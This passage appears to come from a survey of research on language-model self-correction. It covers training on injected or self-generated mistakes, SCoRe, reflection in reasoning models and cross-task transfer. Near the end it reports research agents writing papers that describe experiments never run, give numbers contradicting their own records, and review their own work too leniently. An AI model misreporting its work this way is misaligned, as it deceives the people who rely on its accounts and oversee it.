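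After writing that it had made a mistake, a model often repeated the same wrong step. The paper is inconsistent about how often this happened. It reports that Qwen2.5 repeated the original error in 25% of the multiplication cases it failed to correct, but also that models almost always repeated an error when they flagged it without correcting it. Qwen2.5 flagged 78% of the errors and corrected 40%, so it had flagged more than half of the errors it failed to correct, and the two statements can't both be right for this model.

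The program's mistakes looked realistic. The researchers gave it 10,000 tries at each of 100 multiplication steps that a twin had got wrong, and it reproduced the exact error in at least 95% of cases. They conclude that a model's errors depend on context in a way that the injected errors do not.

One possible reason is that the program placed errors in steps chosen at random. If a model gets one sum in a hundred wrong, about 99% of these errors will fall on sums it can do. It can then learn to flag errors by redoing the sum, which doesn't work on its own errors if it gets the same wrong total again. This would also explain why the model repeats its mistake.

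This fits multiplication better than Sudoku, where a model can catch an illegal move by checking the row, column and block. But only half of the injected Sudoku errors were illegal moves. The other half filled a cell that still had several possible numbers, which is harder to spot. If the twins mostly made errors of the second kind, flagging rates would fall for that reason alone. The researchers measured how well their program covered real errors only for multiplication.

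### How the two designs differ

Training on program-written mistakes helped in Ye's study but largely failed in Wu's. One obvious difference is that Ye's models learned to correct mistakes from the beginning, as they learned to solve problems, while Wu's learned to do so after they had already formed habits. Ye's models also saw far more corrections, with mistakes at up to half of all steps.

The mistakes also differ. In Ye's data, the model goes back after naming a quantity but before computing anything. To recover, it only has to choose a different quantity, and often several would work. In Wu's multiplication data, the model has already written a wrong total and has to redo the sum to find the one correct total.

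Ye and colleagues varied the rate of mistakes in the training data and the stage of training separately. Average accuracy rose from 93.3% with a 5% chance of a mistake to 97.5% with a 50% chance, and light fine-tuning did worse than pretraining at the same rate. But neither study compared the two kinds of mistake on the same task, so it isn't clear how much the kind of mistake matters. Both studies measured final accuracy, but only Wu and colleagues tested directly whether models recover from a given error. Ye's models might do less well on such a test than their final accuracy suggests.

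### Why imitating corrections fails

Wu's results don't show whether real mistakes would have worked better. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues started with real ones. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition problems from the MATH dataset, then asked it to correct any error and rewrite its solution, without telling it whether the solution contained an error. They used its responses to train it by imitation in several ways. They also developed SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method that trains the model on new attempts it generates itself.

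The table shows accuracy on the first and second attempts. The last two columns give the share of all problems on which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one (fixed) or a right answer to a wrong one (spoiled).

| Training | First (%) | Second (%) | Fixed (%) | Spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating its successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
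| Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model trained to imitate only successful revisions learns that a second attempt should change the answer, so it still changes right answers to wrong ones. To teach the model when to leave an answer alone, the researchers added pairs in which both answers were right. With the data in the fourth row, the model then never corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

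This is an extreme case of what Kumar and colleagues call behavior collapse, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it with trivial edits or none. They measured how much the text changed between attempts and found that the models trained by imitation often changed nothing.

The other problem was that the collected mistakes stopped matching the model's own as training changed it. During training on pairs, the researchers tested how well the model corrected first attempts saved from the original model and new attempts of its own. It got better at correcting the saved attempts, including some on problems outside the training set, and worse at correcting its own.

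A programming experiment shows the same thing. Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 47.3% of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older model. Training on pairs raised this to 59.8%, and SCoRe raised it to 60.6%. But the pair-trained model's improvement didn't carry over to its own programs, and revising them lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. With SCoRe, revision raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

### How SCoRe works

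Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch because the model trains on attempts it has just made, but this doesn't automatically prevent collapse. If training rewards a correct second answer, the model can learn either to fix its first answer or to get the first answer right and repeat it. Both strategies earn the same reward on the training problems. When Kumar and colleagues tried this, both attempts became more accurate, but the difference in accuracy between them didn't grow.

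In the first of SCoRe's two stages, training rewards only the model's second attempt and heavily penalizes any change in its first attempts. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's first attempts and the original model's. First attempts therefore stay about as flawed as they were, and reward can increase only if second attempts improve on them.

In stage two, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

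bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 10, so a second attempt earns 11 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and −10 for changing a right one to a wrong one.

The training credits each attempt only with its own reward, so the bonus does not encourage the model to get the first answer wrong on purpose. This holds even though a wrong answer followed by a correct one receives a total reward of 11, while two right answers receive only 2.

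Both stages contribute. The full method raised accuracy by 4.4 points between attempts, compared with 2.2 points without stage one and 2.6 points without the bonus.

### What the 15.6 points measure

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points on MATH and by 9.1 points on HumanEval, the programming test. Both figures measure how much training improved the change in accuracy between the first and second attempts, not how much it improved accuracy itself. On MATH, the model lost 11.2 points between attempts before the training and gained 4.4 after it, a difference of 15.6. On HumanEval, the gain between attempts rose from 3.0 points to 12.2.

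Most of the improvement on MATH came from the model spoiling fewer right answers. The share of problems on which it did so fell by 14.4 points, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose by only 1.2. It had fewer wrong answers left to fix, however, and the share of those that it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%. In programming, most of the gain came from fixing more wrong answers, with the share of problems fixed nearly doubling from 7.9% to 15.2%.

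A model trained by reinforcement learning on single answers is a tougher comparison than the untrained model. Its first attempts were 61.8% accurate on MATH, so SCoRe's 64.4% after two attempts is only 2.6 points higher. But correction also helped when the researchers gave every method the same number of attempts. Generating 32 solutions per problem and taking a majority vote added 7.4 points to accuracy, while generating 16, revising each once, and then voting added 10.5. This is better evidence than the headline figures that revising can be worth the computation.

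### Correcting one step at a time

SCoRe's model finishes an answer before revising it, whereas *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) trains models to correct a wrong step before going on to the next. Its method, SFS-DPO, first uses about 10,000 examples to teach a model to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. This stage is an existing method called Step-DPO, and its examples contain no corrections.

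The second stage uses 8,416 examples in which the wrong step is already in the solution. The model then learns to prefer a continuation that flags the mistake and gives the right step over one that carries on regardless. The loss for each example is

−log σ(β × (gain for correcting − gain for carrying on))

where each gain is how much training has raised the log-probability of that continuation, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls the strength of the effect. The paper calls this reinforcement learning, but the model doesn't attempt any problems during training. It learns from a fixed set of pairs, and all seven models in the study used the same set. The mistakes can't have matched the current errors of each one.

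Average accuracy across the seven models rose by 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. A variant in which GPT-4o explained each mistake gained 1.4 and 0.9 points. Much of the improvement came from the first stage. Adding the correction stage to Step-DPO gained only 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K, averaged over the reported scores. Without the first stage, both of the Qwen2-7B models tested did worse on MATH than with no training.

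A method that catches more errors can still produce a less accurate model. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, SFS-DPO flagged 33% of wrong steps, while two other correction methods flagged 50 to 55%, but SFS-DPO was more accurate on both tests. The other two methods left the model less accurate than before training, which suggests that they also led it to change correct steps.

### When a model's own mistakes are not enough

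If the mismatch were the only problem, training on a model's own mistakes should solve it. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested something close to this in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. They collected wrong solutions from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and used GPT-5.6-Sol to mark an error in each and write an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the same Qwen3 model, which was also shown the worked solution, then wrote the correction. They kept only corrections that reached the right answer and didn't depend on the reader seeing the worked solution.

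The trained models became better at predicting corrections on problems they hadn't seen. But when they had to continue from a wrong step themselves, they recovered less often than models given the researchers' standard training, which didn't include these corrections. Replacing all of the standard training with corrections lowered accuracy on five mathematics competitions by 7.3 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger, compared with the original models. The recovery test used only 20 to 25 problems per model, and the original models already got 86 to 92% right, so there was little room to improve. Still, the results show that a model can learn to predict corrections without using them in its own work.

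Another of their experiments suggests that a good correction may teach little about detection because a model given the right answer doesn't need to find the mistake. Given the worked solution, the models recovered from 74.5–88.5% of errors. When asked whether the reasoning so far was correct, they recognized only 13–25.5% of the faulty solutions.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and counted how often a model stopped, started again and did better. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic examples of self-correction likewise made it start again more often without making its new attempts more likely to be an improvement. They tried only one training recipe.

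Reinforcement learning does not always teach a model to correct itself. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied it to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then gave them 100 wrong solutions from each of GSM8K and MATH to correct. The training produced neither self-correction in Korean nor much better reasoning. This would be expected if the reward can only strengthen corrections that a model already makes sometimes.

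### Tests outside the training tasks

Most of these experiments can't show whether correction is a general skill, because the models were tested on the kind of task they had been trained on.

| Study | Source of mistakes | Training task | Test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | A program | Artificial word problems | Longer problems of the same kind, or new questions about them |
| Wu and colleagues | A program | Multiplication or Sudoku | The same task |
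| Kumar and colleagues | The model during training | MATH, or short Python programs | Other MATH problems, or other short Python programs |
| SFS-DPO | A fixed collection | MATH and GSM8K | The same, plus exam mathematics and university science |
| Qiu and Agarwal | A fixed collection | Mathematics | Mathematics |

Kumar and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics and programming, and didn't test either on the other subject. SFS-DPO's university problems are the closest the table comes to a new task. The correction stage raised Step-DPO's score on them by about 2.5 percentage points, but the test has only 272 problems, so the gain is about seven more correct answers per model.

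Two other studies did test new tasks. *S²R* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to check and correct its work in mathematics, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose on all four tests outside mathematics, including from 37.9% to 61.6% on FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning. The paper concludes that checking and correcting are general skills. However, the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions. The standard version, which had, also scored 61.6% on FOLIO without S²R's correction training. The S²R model beat the standard version on the other three tests, but all these results are final scores, which don't show how many errors the model corrected.

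*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) trained models to use a teacher's comments over several turns. After training only on mathematics, a model also improved more over a conversation about programming than it had before training, although its first answers were about as good. This is fairly good evidence that learning to use feedback transfers between subjects. But the teacher could see the program's test results, so the model had external help detecting its mistakes.

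### Synthetic data or someone else's mistakes

On this evidence, it matters more whether the mistakes in the training data match those the model currently makes than whether the data is synthetic. Kumar's pairs contained mistakes by an earlier version of the same model, and training on them did not teach the model to correct its new ones. SCoRe also used only machine-generated text, but the mistakes came from the model as it was being trained, and the method worked. Ye's results show that even mistakes written by a program can help, at least in pretraining on a narrow task.

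*DMax* (2026) applies the same idea to diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once and then refine their guesses. It trains a model to correct its own predictions rather than text with random words substituted, because random substitutions look nothing like the errors the model has to correct in use.

SCoRe changed both how the model learns and where the mistakes come from, so comparing it with imitation doesn't fully separate the two effects. When Kumar and colleagues kept stage one but replaced the reinforcement learning in stage two with imitation of successful revisions, the gain between attempts halved to 2.2 points and final accuracy fell from 64.4% to 58.4%. Some of SCoRe's success therefore probably comes from rewarding the model for fixing wrong answers and penalizing it for spoiling right ones. Training on the model's current mistakes seems to be important,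 but the model also needs training that rewards fixing them and enough ability in the subject to do so.

If this is right, developers can't build one library of corrections and use it for every model, because a model's mistakes change as it improves. Reinforcement learning can keep training the model on its current mistakes, but only if an automatic check exists to supply the reward. For tasks without such a check, the ability to correct errors would have to transfer from tasks that have one.

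## Self-correction in reasoning models and its transfer between tasks

If correction is a general skill, the checking that reasoning models learn on mathematics and programming should also help them fix mistakes in work that a program can't grade. For this to happen, the checking must actually repair errors, and a chain of thought full of "Wait" and "let me double-check" may only appear to do so.

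### Checking that nobody demonstrated

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its work without being shown how. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it from a base model without supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting the right tags around its reasoning and answer, regardless of what the reasoning contained. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses grew much longer. It began to re-examine its steps and try alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

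A reward for final answers can have this effect because training compares several attempts at the same question. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, had the model write 16 attempts and gave each one an advantage based on its reward r:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that 8 of the 16 attempts include a check and 3 of those are right, while only 1 of the 8 without a check is right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantages add up to about 2.3 for the attempts with a check and −2.3 for those without, so the model learns to check more often. In the same way, it would learn any other habit that was more common in right attempts, whether or not the habit had helped.

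DeepSeek calls its best-known example an "aha moment". While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model breaks off, writes "Wait, wait. Wait", and goes back to the original equation. It then squares both sides, as it had the first time. The printed excerpt ends soon afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the model fixed anything.

R1-Zero is clearer evidence than its successor R1. DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of example chains of thought and later added more supervised fine-tuning, so R1 may have learned some of its checking by imitation. But R1-Zero also started from a pretrained base model, and pretraining text contains many examples of people checking their work.

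### Why one small model improved and another didn't

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models of about the same size identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but by the end of training Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

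Before the training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from failing approaches more often than Llama did. Training can't reinforce checking if none of a model's attempts includes a check. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also seldom backtracked, so size alone didn't solve the problem.

To test this explanation, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that included checking and backtracking, and fine-tuned Llama on them before the reinforcement learning. After that training, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or one padded with placeholder text, left Llama at 30 to 35%, so longer output alone was not enough. Examples that all ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

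That last result makes sense if the examples only have to teach the habit, because reinforcement learning then rewards the model when the habit leads to a right answer. Wu and colleagues used imitation alone, and their models learned to correct a program's errors but not their own. Gandhi's models went on to practice on their own mistakes. This is a plausible explanation for the different outcomes, but the tasks also differ.

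Checking is unusually easy in Countdown because the model only has to compare a number with the target. The researchers also worried that examples drawn from the puzzle might not generalize, so they continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages, selected and processed to contain more checking and backtracking. Llama again caught up with Qwen. This suggests that a model can learn the habit from text about other mathematics and use it in this puzzle, although the two aren't very different.

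Qwen's checks also became less visible as it improved. Early on it wrote comments like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found one that worked. Counting words such as "wait" can therefore miss some checks and include others that do nothing.

### Checks after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what reasoning models gain by continuing to think after they have an answer. They collected chains of thought from eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked each place where the reasoning reached a possible final answer. The researchers counted everything after the first of these as reflection.

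More than 90% of the reflections left the answer as it was, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure sounds worse than it is, because a model that is right the first time should confirm its answer. A model that corrects a mistake and then confirms the new answer five times also adds five confirmations to the count and only one correction. The gain in accuracy is more informative. If 75% of a model's first answers are right, a gain of 2.5 points means that it fixed a tenth of its wrong answers, after subtracting any right answers it made wrong. That benefit is real but small given how much extra text the model writes.

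Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even less self-correction. On their mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five wrong answers by checking its work after answering, and all five had only formatting errors. QwQ, another reasoning model, fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning, so they would tend to repeat any mistake in it.

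The same researchers then took 62 wrong answers that the two models had failed to correct. They cut off each chain of thought after the wrong answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the answers. But asking a model to explain a failure strongly implies that there was one, and the researchers tried the prompt only on wrong answers and didn't compare it with having the model try again. The result suggests that the models could repair many errors they hadn't noticed, as ordinary models did in *Self-Correction Bench* when "Wait" was added. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored its own work more effectively, so the failures of early 2025 may not be typical of later models.

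Some self-checks appear to be unnecessary. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that prevents a model from writing "wait" whenever the model gives that word a low probability. The method shortened the outputs of five models by 8.4 to 18.7%, with nearly the same accuracy. It didn't block high-probability uses of "wait", so the result doesn't show that those were unnecessary.

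### Correction before the first answer

A model can also correct a mistake before it states any answer. Suppose a model calculating 17 × 24 writes 58 for 17 × 4, changes this to 68, and arrives at 408. Kang and colleagues would count 408 as a correct first answer and would not count the change from 58 to 68 as a correction.

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes identifies the cause of an error before trying again. In one geometry problem that Chen and Wu's group studied, it calculated a triangle's area as 81, although the problem gave an area of 288 for just one part of the triangle. The model traced the error to coordinates it had taken from the code that drew the diagram, which wasn't to scale, and started over. The researchers describe this as uncommon. More often, the model restarted without identifying what had gone wrong.

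The Countdown experiment is better evidence that checking before an answer can matter, because the researchers changed the habit and accuracy changed with it. But much of this checking is search. A model that tries 8 × 35, gets 280, which is too high, and tries something else has rejected a candidate without necessarily making a mistake. This skill is valuable, but it may differ from noticing a false step in an argument the model had treated as correct.

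Evidence on whether models recover from such false steps is mixed. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench* and recovered well from errors that von Recum and colleagues inserted. But Phan and colleagues found that models rarely recovered when their reasoning went wrong on its own.

Kang and colleagues also ran a training experiment, which suggests that reflection in the training data helps models avoid errors more than correct them. They cut off reasoning models' chains of thought after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and fine-tuned two ordinary models on each version. Every version had 28 million tokens, so those with more reflection covered fewer problems. Training on six answers instead of one raised final accuracy by about four points. Almost all of the gain came from better first answers, while later reflection contributed 0.3 points.

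The researchers conclude that reflection in the training data helps models solve problems on the first try, perhaps by showing them several routes to each solution. But these examples could hardly have taught a model to fix a wrong answer, because the researchers kept only chains of thought whose first answer was right, so the reflections came after a correct answer. The models might also have learned to catch more mistakes before giving a first answer, which this measurement would also show as success on the first try.

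### A task with many possible answers

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, gave eight models a task that, unlike a mathematics problem, has many right answers. The models had to produce questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known example, someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. The bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and the question is what the ball cost. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. The models had to invent new questions in one version of the task, and find existing trick questions that weren't already in the test in the other.

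Three language models judged the results. The tested models were then told which questions had failed, wrote an explanation and advice for themselves, and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed for the same reason as the first, compared with 75% expected by chance. In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads, incorrectly stated that it wasn't in the test, and repeated the choice and the justification on its second attempt.

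The gain looks less impressive beside what a plain second try would achieve. When inventing questions, the models succeeded 17.2% of the time at first. If each failed question had the same chance again, the total would reach about 31%, but the models reached only 28.1%. For finding questions, the same calculation predicts about 49%, and they reached 60.2%. So reflection may have helped with the search task, but there is no sign that it helped with invention. (As with the SAT puzzles, this calculation is generous to plain retrying.)

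Reasoning models did no better than the others. In the paper's per-model scores, the five reasoning models gained about 22 points on average, as did the other three. The study is small, with eight sessions per model, and human reviewers agreed only moderately with the language models' verdicts. But the failed questions had already been identified, so the models' difficulty was with repairing them. Learning to check mathematics didn't seem to help the reasoning models follow a short list of rules.

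### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

A more direct way to test transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math problems. They trained one to imitate correct solutions written by a larger reasoning model, and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. The table gives percentage scores on some of the tests.

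| Test | Subject | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA | Science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

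Both methods worked well on the AIME. But the model trained by imitation got worse on seven of the study's 12 tests, while the model trained by reinforcement learning improved on all 12. The researchers found a similar pattern among more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, though those models also differ in many other ways.

Reinforcement learning also changed the model's next-token probabilities less than imitation did, probably because the model learned from its own attempts instead of another model's text. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mostly made logical words such as "But" and "So" more likely, whereas imitation also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

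This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics can improve results on other tasks, but much weaker evidence that correction transfers, because the tests measured only final accuracy. Training also started from a base model, which often doesn't answer in the format a test requires. That may explain why planning scores rose from 10.7% to over 65% with either method. *S²R* had a similar problem.

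All of these tests have answers that can be marked right or wrong. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) extended the comparison to open-ended tasks. It varied the training prompts and the source of the reward, which was either an automatic check or a reward model that scores responses, as in RLHF. Reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics with checked answers. Transfer from mathematics to open-ended tasks was limited. Open-ended results kept improving only when training combined a reward model with open-ended prompts. With an automatic check, they soon stopped improving, whatever the prompts.

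This counts against the hope that training models on tasks with easily checked answers will improve them equally on other tasks. It also changes the interpretation of Huan's results, because if training on chat prompts raises mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics, the models must be gaining something broader than skill at checking calculations, perhaps a greater tendency to use knowledge they already have. The experiments used short responses without a reasoning mode, so they don't show how well habits of checking in a long chain of thought would transfer.

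### Lessons from an agent's own failures

Another approach lets agents keep learning after their developers finish training them. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), an agent that fails a task reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead. It then uses LoRA to train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on these examples and tries the task again. The agent stores the adapter and can load it after failing a task with a similar description, instead of training a new one. If the attempt with an adapter fails, the agent gets one last try without it.

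The researchers gave an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B all 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA in random order and let it store only three adapters. Its success rate rose from 36.4% on first attempts to 52.7% with the whole procedure.

Part of that gain comes from having more attempts. In another run on GAIA, the agent solved 38.8% of the tasks at first. Counting a task as solved if any of three ordinary attempts succeeded added 10.9 points, while the full method, which was not limited to three adapters, added 17.0. The lessons therefore added perhaps six points. The agent also had external feedback, because it retried only the tasks it had failed, and GAIA's scoring identifies failures by comparing each answer with the correct one.

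To test transfer, Kansal and colleagues stopped adding lessons and gave the agent new tasks. With 28 adapters from GAIA's easiest level, the agent recovered from nine failures on 86 harder tasks, raising its success rate from 40.7% to 51.2%. With two ordinary attempts per task, the success rate was only 43%. If the agent also made a final attempt without an adapter, that third attempt accounts for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

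They also tested whether lessons from one category of office work helped with another. The agent had failed six of 24 workflow tasks. With three adapters trained on operations tasks, it solved three of those six, raising its success rate from 75% to 87.5%. Three tasks are too few to conclude much from, especially as a plain retry might have solved some of them.

Some lessons carry over to harder or related tasks, but this isn't yet a general ability to correct errors. The new tasks came from the same benchmark as the old ones, and the agent performed worse with an adapter that didn't match the task than with none. It therefore depends on a separate program that compares task descriptions to choose the right adapter.

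Lessons also failed to prevent most repeated mistakes. The researchers retested the agent three times on each of 185 tasks it had previously failed, allowing up to two attempts each time. Without lessons, it succeeded all three times on 9.7% of the tasks. With lessons, this rose to 18.9%, so the agent still couldn't reliably complete about four in five of them.

### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient programs can approximate the best solution to many optimization problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses OpenAI's proof in the October 2026 blog post *The Mathocalypse*. The proof also has a formal version for the proof checker Lean.

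No successful proof of this conjecture existed, so nobody could have trained a model on examples of failed proofs being corrected into one. The strictest version of the view that each task needs its own correction data can't explain such results. A milder version can, because the mistakes in new proofs, such as a missing case or a reversed inequality, also occur in attempts at the problems that developers use for training.

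A finished proof doesn't show how many mistakes the system made or whether it corrected them. A system could write many complete proofs and keep one that passes the checker. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would produce at least one valid proof 63% of the time without any correction.

For long proofs, this strategy works only if the error rate is very low, because otherwise almost every attempt would contain a mistake. A system with a higher error rate would have to find and repair mistakes as it went along.

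Few other fields have external feedback as good as that in formal mathematics, where a system can consult a proof checker like Lean thousands of times. Proofs produced this way are strong evidence that AI can keep a long argument correct when such a check is available. They are much weaker evidence that a model can correct a business plan or a historical argument, where it may have to notice for itself that its main idea is wrong.

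### Research without an answer to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but point out that most tests of whether it can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two papers on AI and had them do their own research and write it up. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One agent had looked for signals inside a neural network that would reveal when it was failing. After a few signals didn't work, the agent concluded that none would, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

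Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, reports that the system used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, failed to backtrack when a method didn't work, reviewed its own paper too leniently, and left much of its time and computing power unused. The system could evidently correct mistakes in carrying out a plan, but it was much worse at recognizing that the plan was bad.

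Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were judging a machine's attempt at their own research. The results also can't show that the gap is growing, which would take repeated tests. Kapoor and his co-authors plan to run such tests regularly.

Agents do much better on research problems that have a score. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) reports results on 100 problems drawn from active scientific research. An agent gets a working solution and up to 12 hours to improve it by running experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol beat an established expert solution on 86% and 81% of the problems, respectively, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. Each experiment tests the agent's latest change, so the agent can discard changes that don't help without judging them by reasoning alone.

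However, a score isn't always enough. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents could measure their progress and spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, yet their best results reached only 15% of the human method's gains. They could detect their failures but had trouble repairing them, because feedback can show that an idea has failed without suggesting a better one.

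Agents can also fail to use checks they already have. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents, each of which wrote 15 papers following up on unpublished research directions from scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check. The most common reasons were that a paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The agents could have found these errors without expert knowledge of the research field, by comparing their papers with the records of what they had done.

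## Patching failures one at a time

Developers could probably stop an agent from submitting papers that contradict its own records by training it to compare the two. But the agent might not also learn to check a budget against its receipts. The same doubt arises whenever a new model gets something right that an older one got wrong. A user publicises a question that a model answered badly, the next model answers it correctly, and soon someone finds a similar question that the new model gets wrong. Critics call this whack-a-mole because they think developers are removing mistakes one by one without making models better at noticing mistakes in general.

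### Filters, narrow training and general improvement

A company can change what users see without changing the model. In late 2024, people discovered that ChatGPT's replies broke off with an error message when it tried to write the name "David Mayer". The same thing happened with a few other names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely wrote that he had gone to prison for bribery. Programmers who connected to OpenAI's models directly could still get them to write these names, so the block was evidently in the software around the model. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake.

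An output filter like this doesn't correct anything. It blocks true sentences about Brian Hood as well as false ones, and it also blocks sentences about anyone else with that name. If the model repeats the false story about "the mayor" without naming him, the filter doesn't block it.

Narrow training, such as fine-tuning a model on a question it got wrong and a few hundred similar ones, would probably fix its answers to that kind of question. A general improvement also helps with tasks that nobody had in mind. A habit of rereading the instructions before answering might have this effect.

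One way to tell these changes apart is to test the model on new variants of the failed case, then on related tasks, then on unrelated ones. Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a list of failures published in April 2025, includes a good case for this test. Sotala told several models to coach a user and ask exactly one question at a time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every version of GPT up to GPT-4o kept asking several at once.

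Suppose the next model follows the rule. A new variant would put the same rule in different words, or apply it to a job interview. A related task would set another limit, such as a maximum of ten sentences. An unrelated task might be tracking an object through a story. The table shows roughly what one would expect.

| Change | Publicised case | Fresh variants | Related tasks | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
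| Output filter | Blocked | Mostly unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Narrow training | Fixed | Mostly fixed | Little better | No better, perhaps worse |
| General improvement | Usually fixed | Usually fixed | Better | Better |

A later comment on Sotala's post describes an odd failure on a related task. Claude Opus 4 had to check whether a coach's messages kept to a maximum of ten sentences, and it repeatedly reported that messages broke the rule because they were shorter than ten sentences.

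The test has two weaknesses. When a model is trained on much of the internet, nobody has a good way to measure how far a task is from its training data, so people have to judge which tasks are related. A new model also usually differs from the old one in many ways, so if it does better on unrelated tasks, the cause may be something other than training on the failed case. Developers can avoid this second problem by training two copies of one model, one with the fix and one without, but outsiders can't.

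### Why one corrected example proves little

When a new model passes a famous test, people often suspect that its developers added the answer by hand. They may have, but the model may also have improved generally, or its pretraining data may include articles about earlier models' failures that give the right answer.

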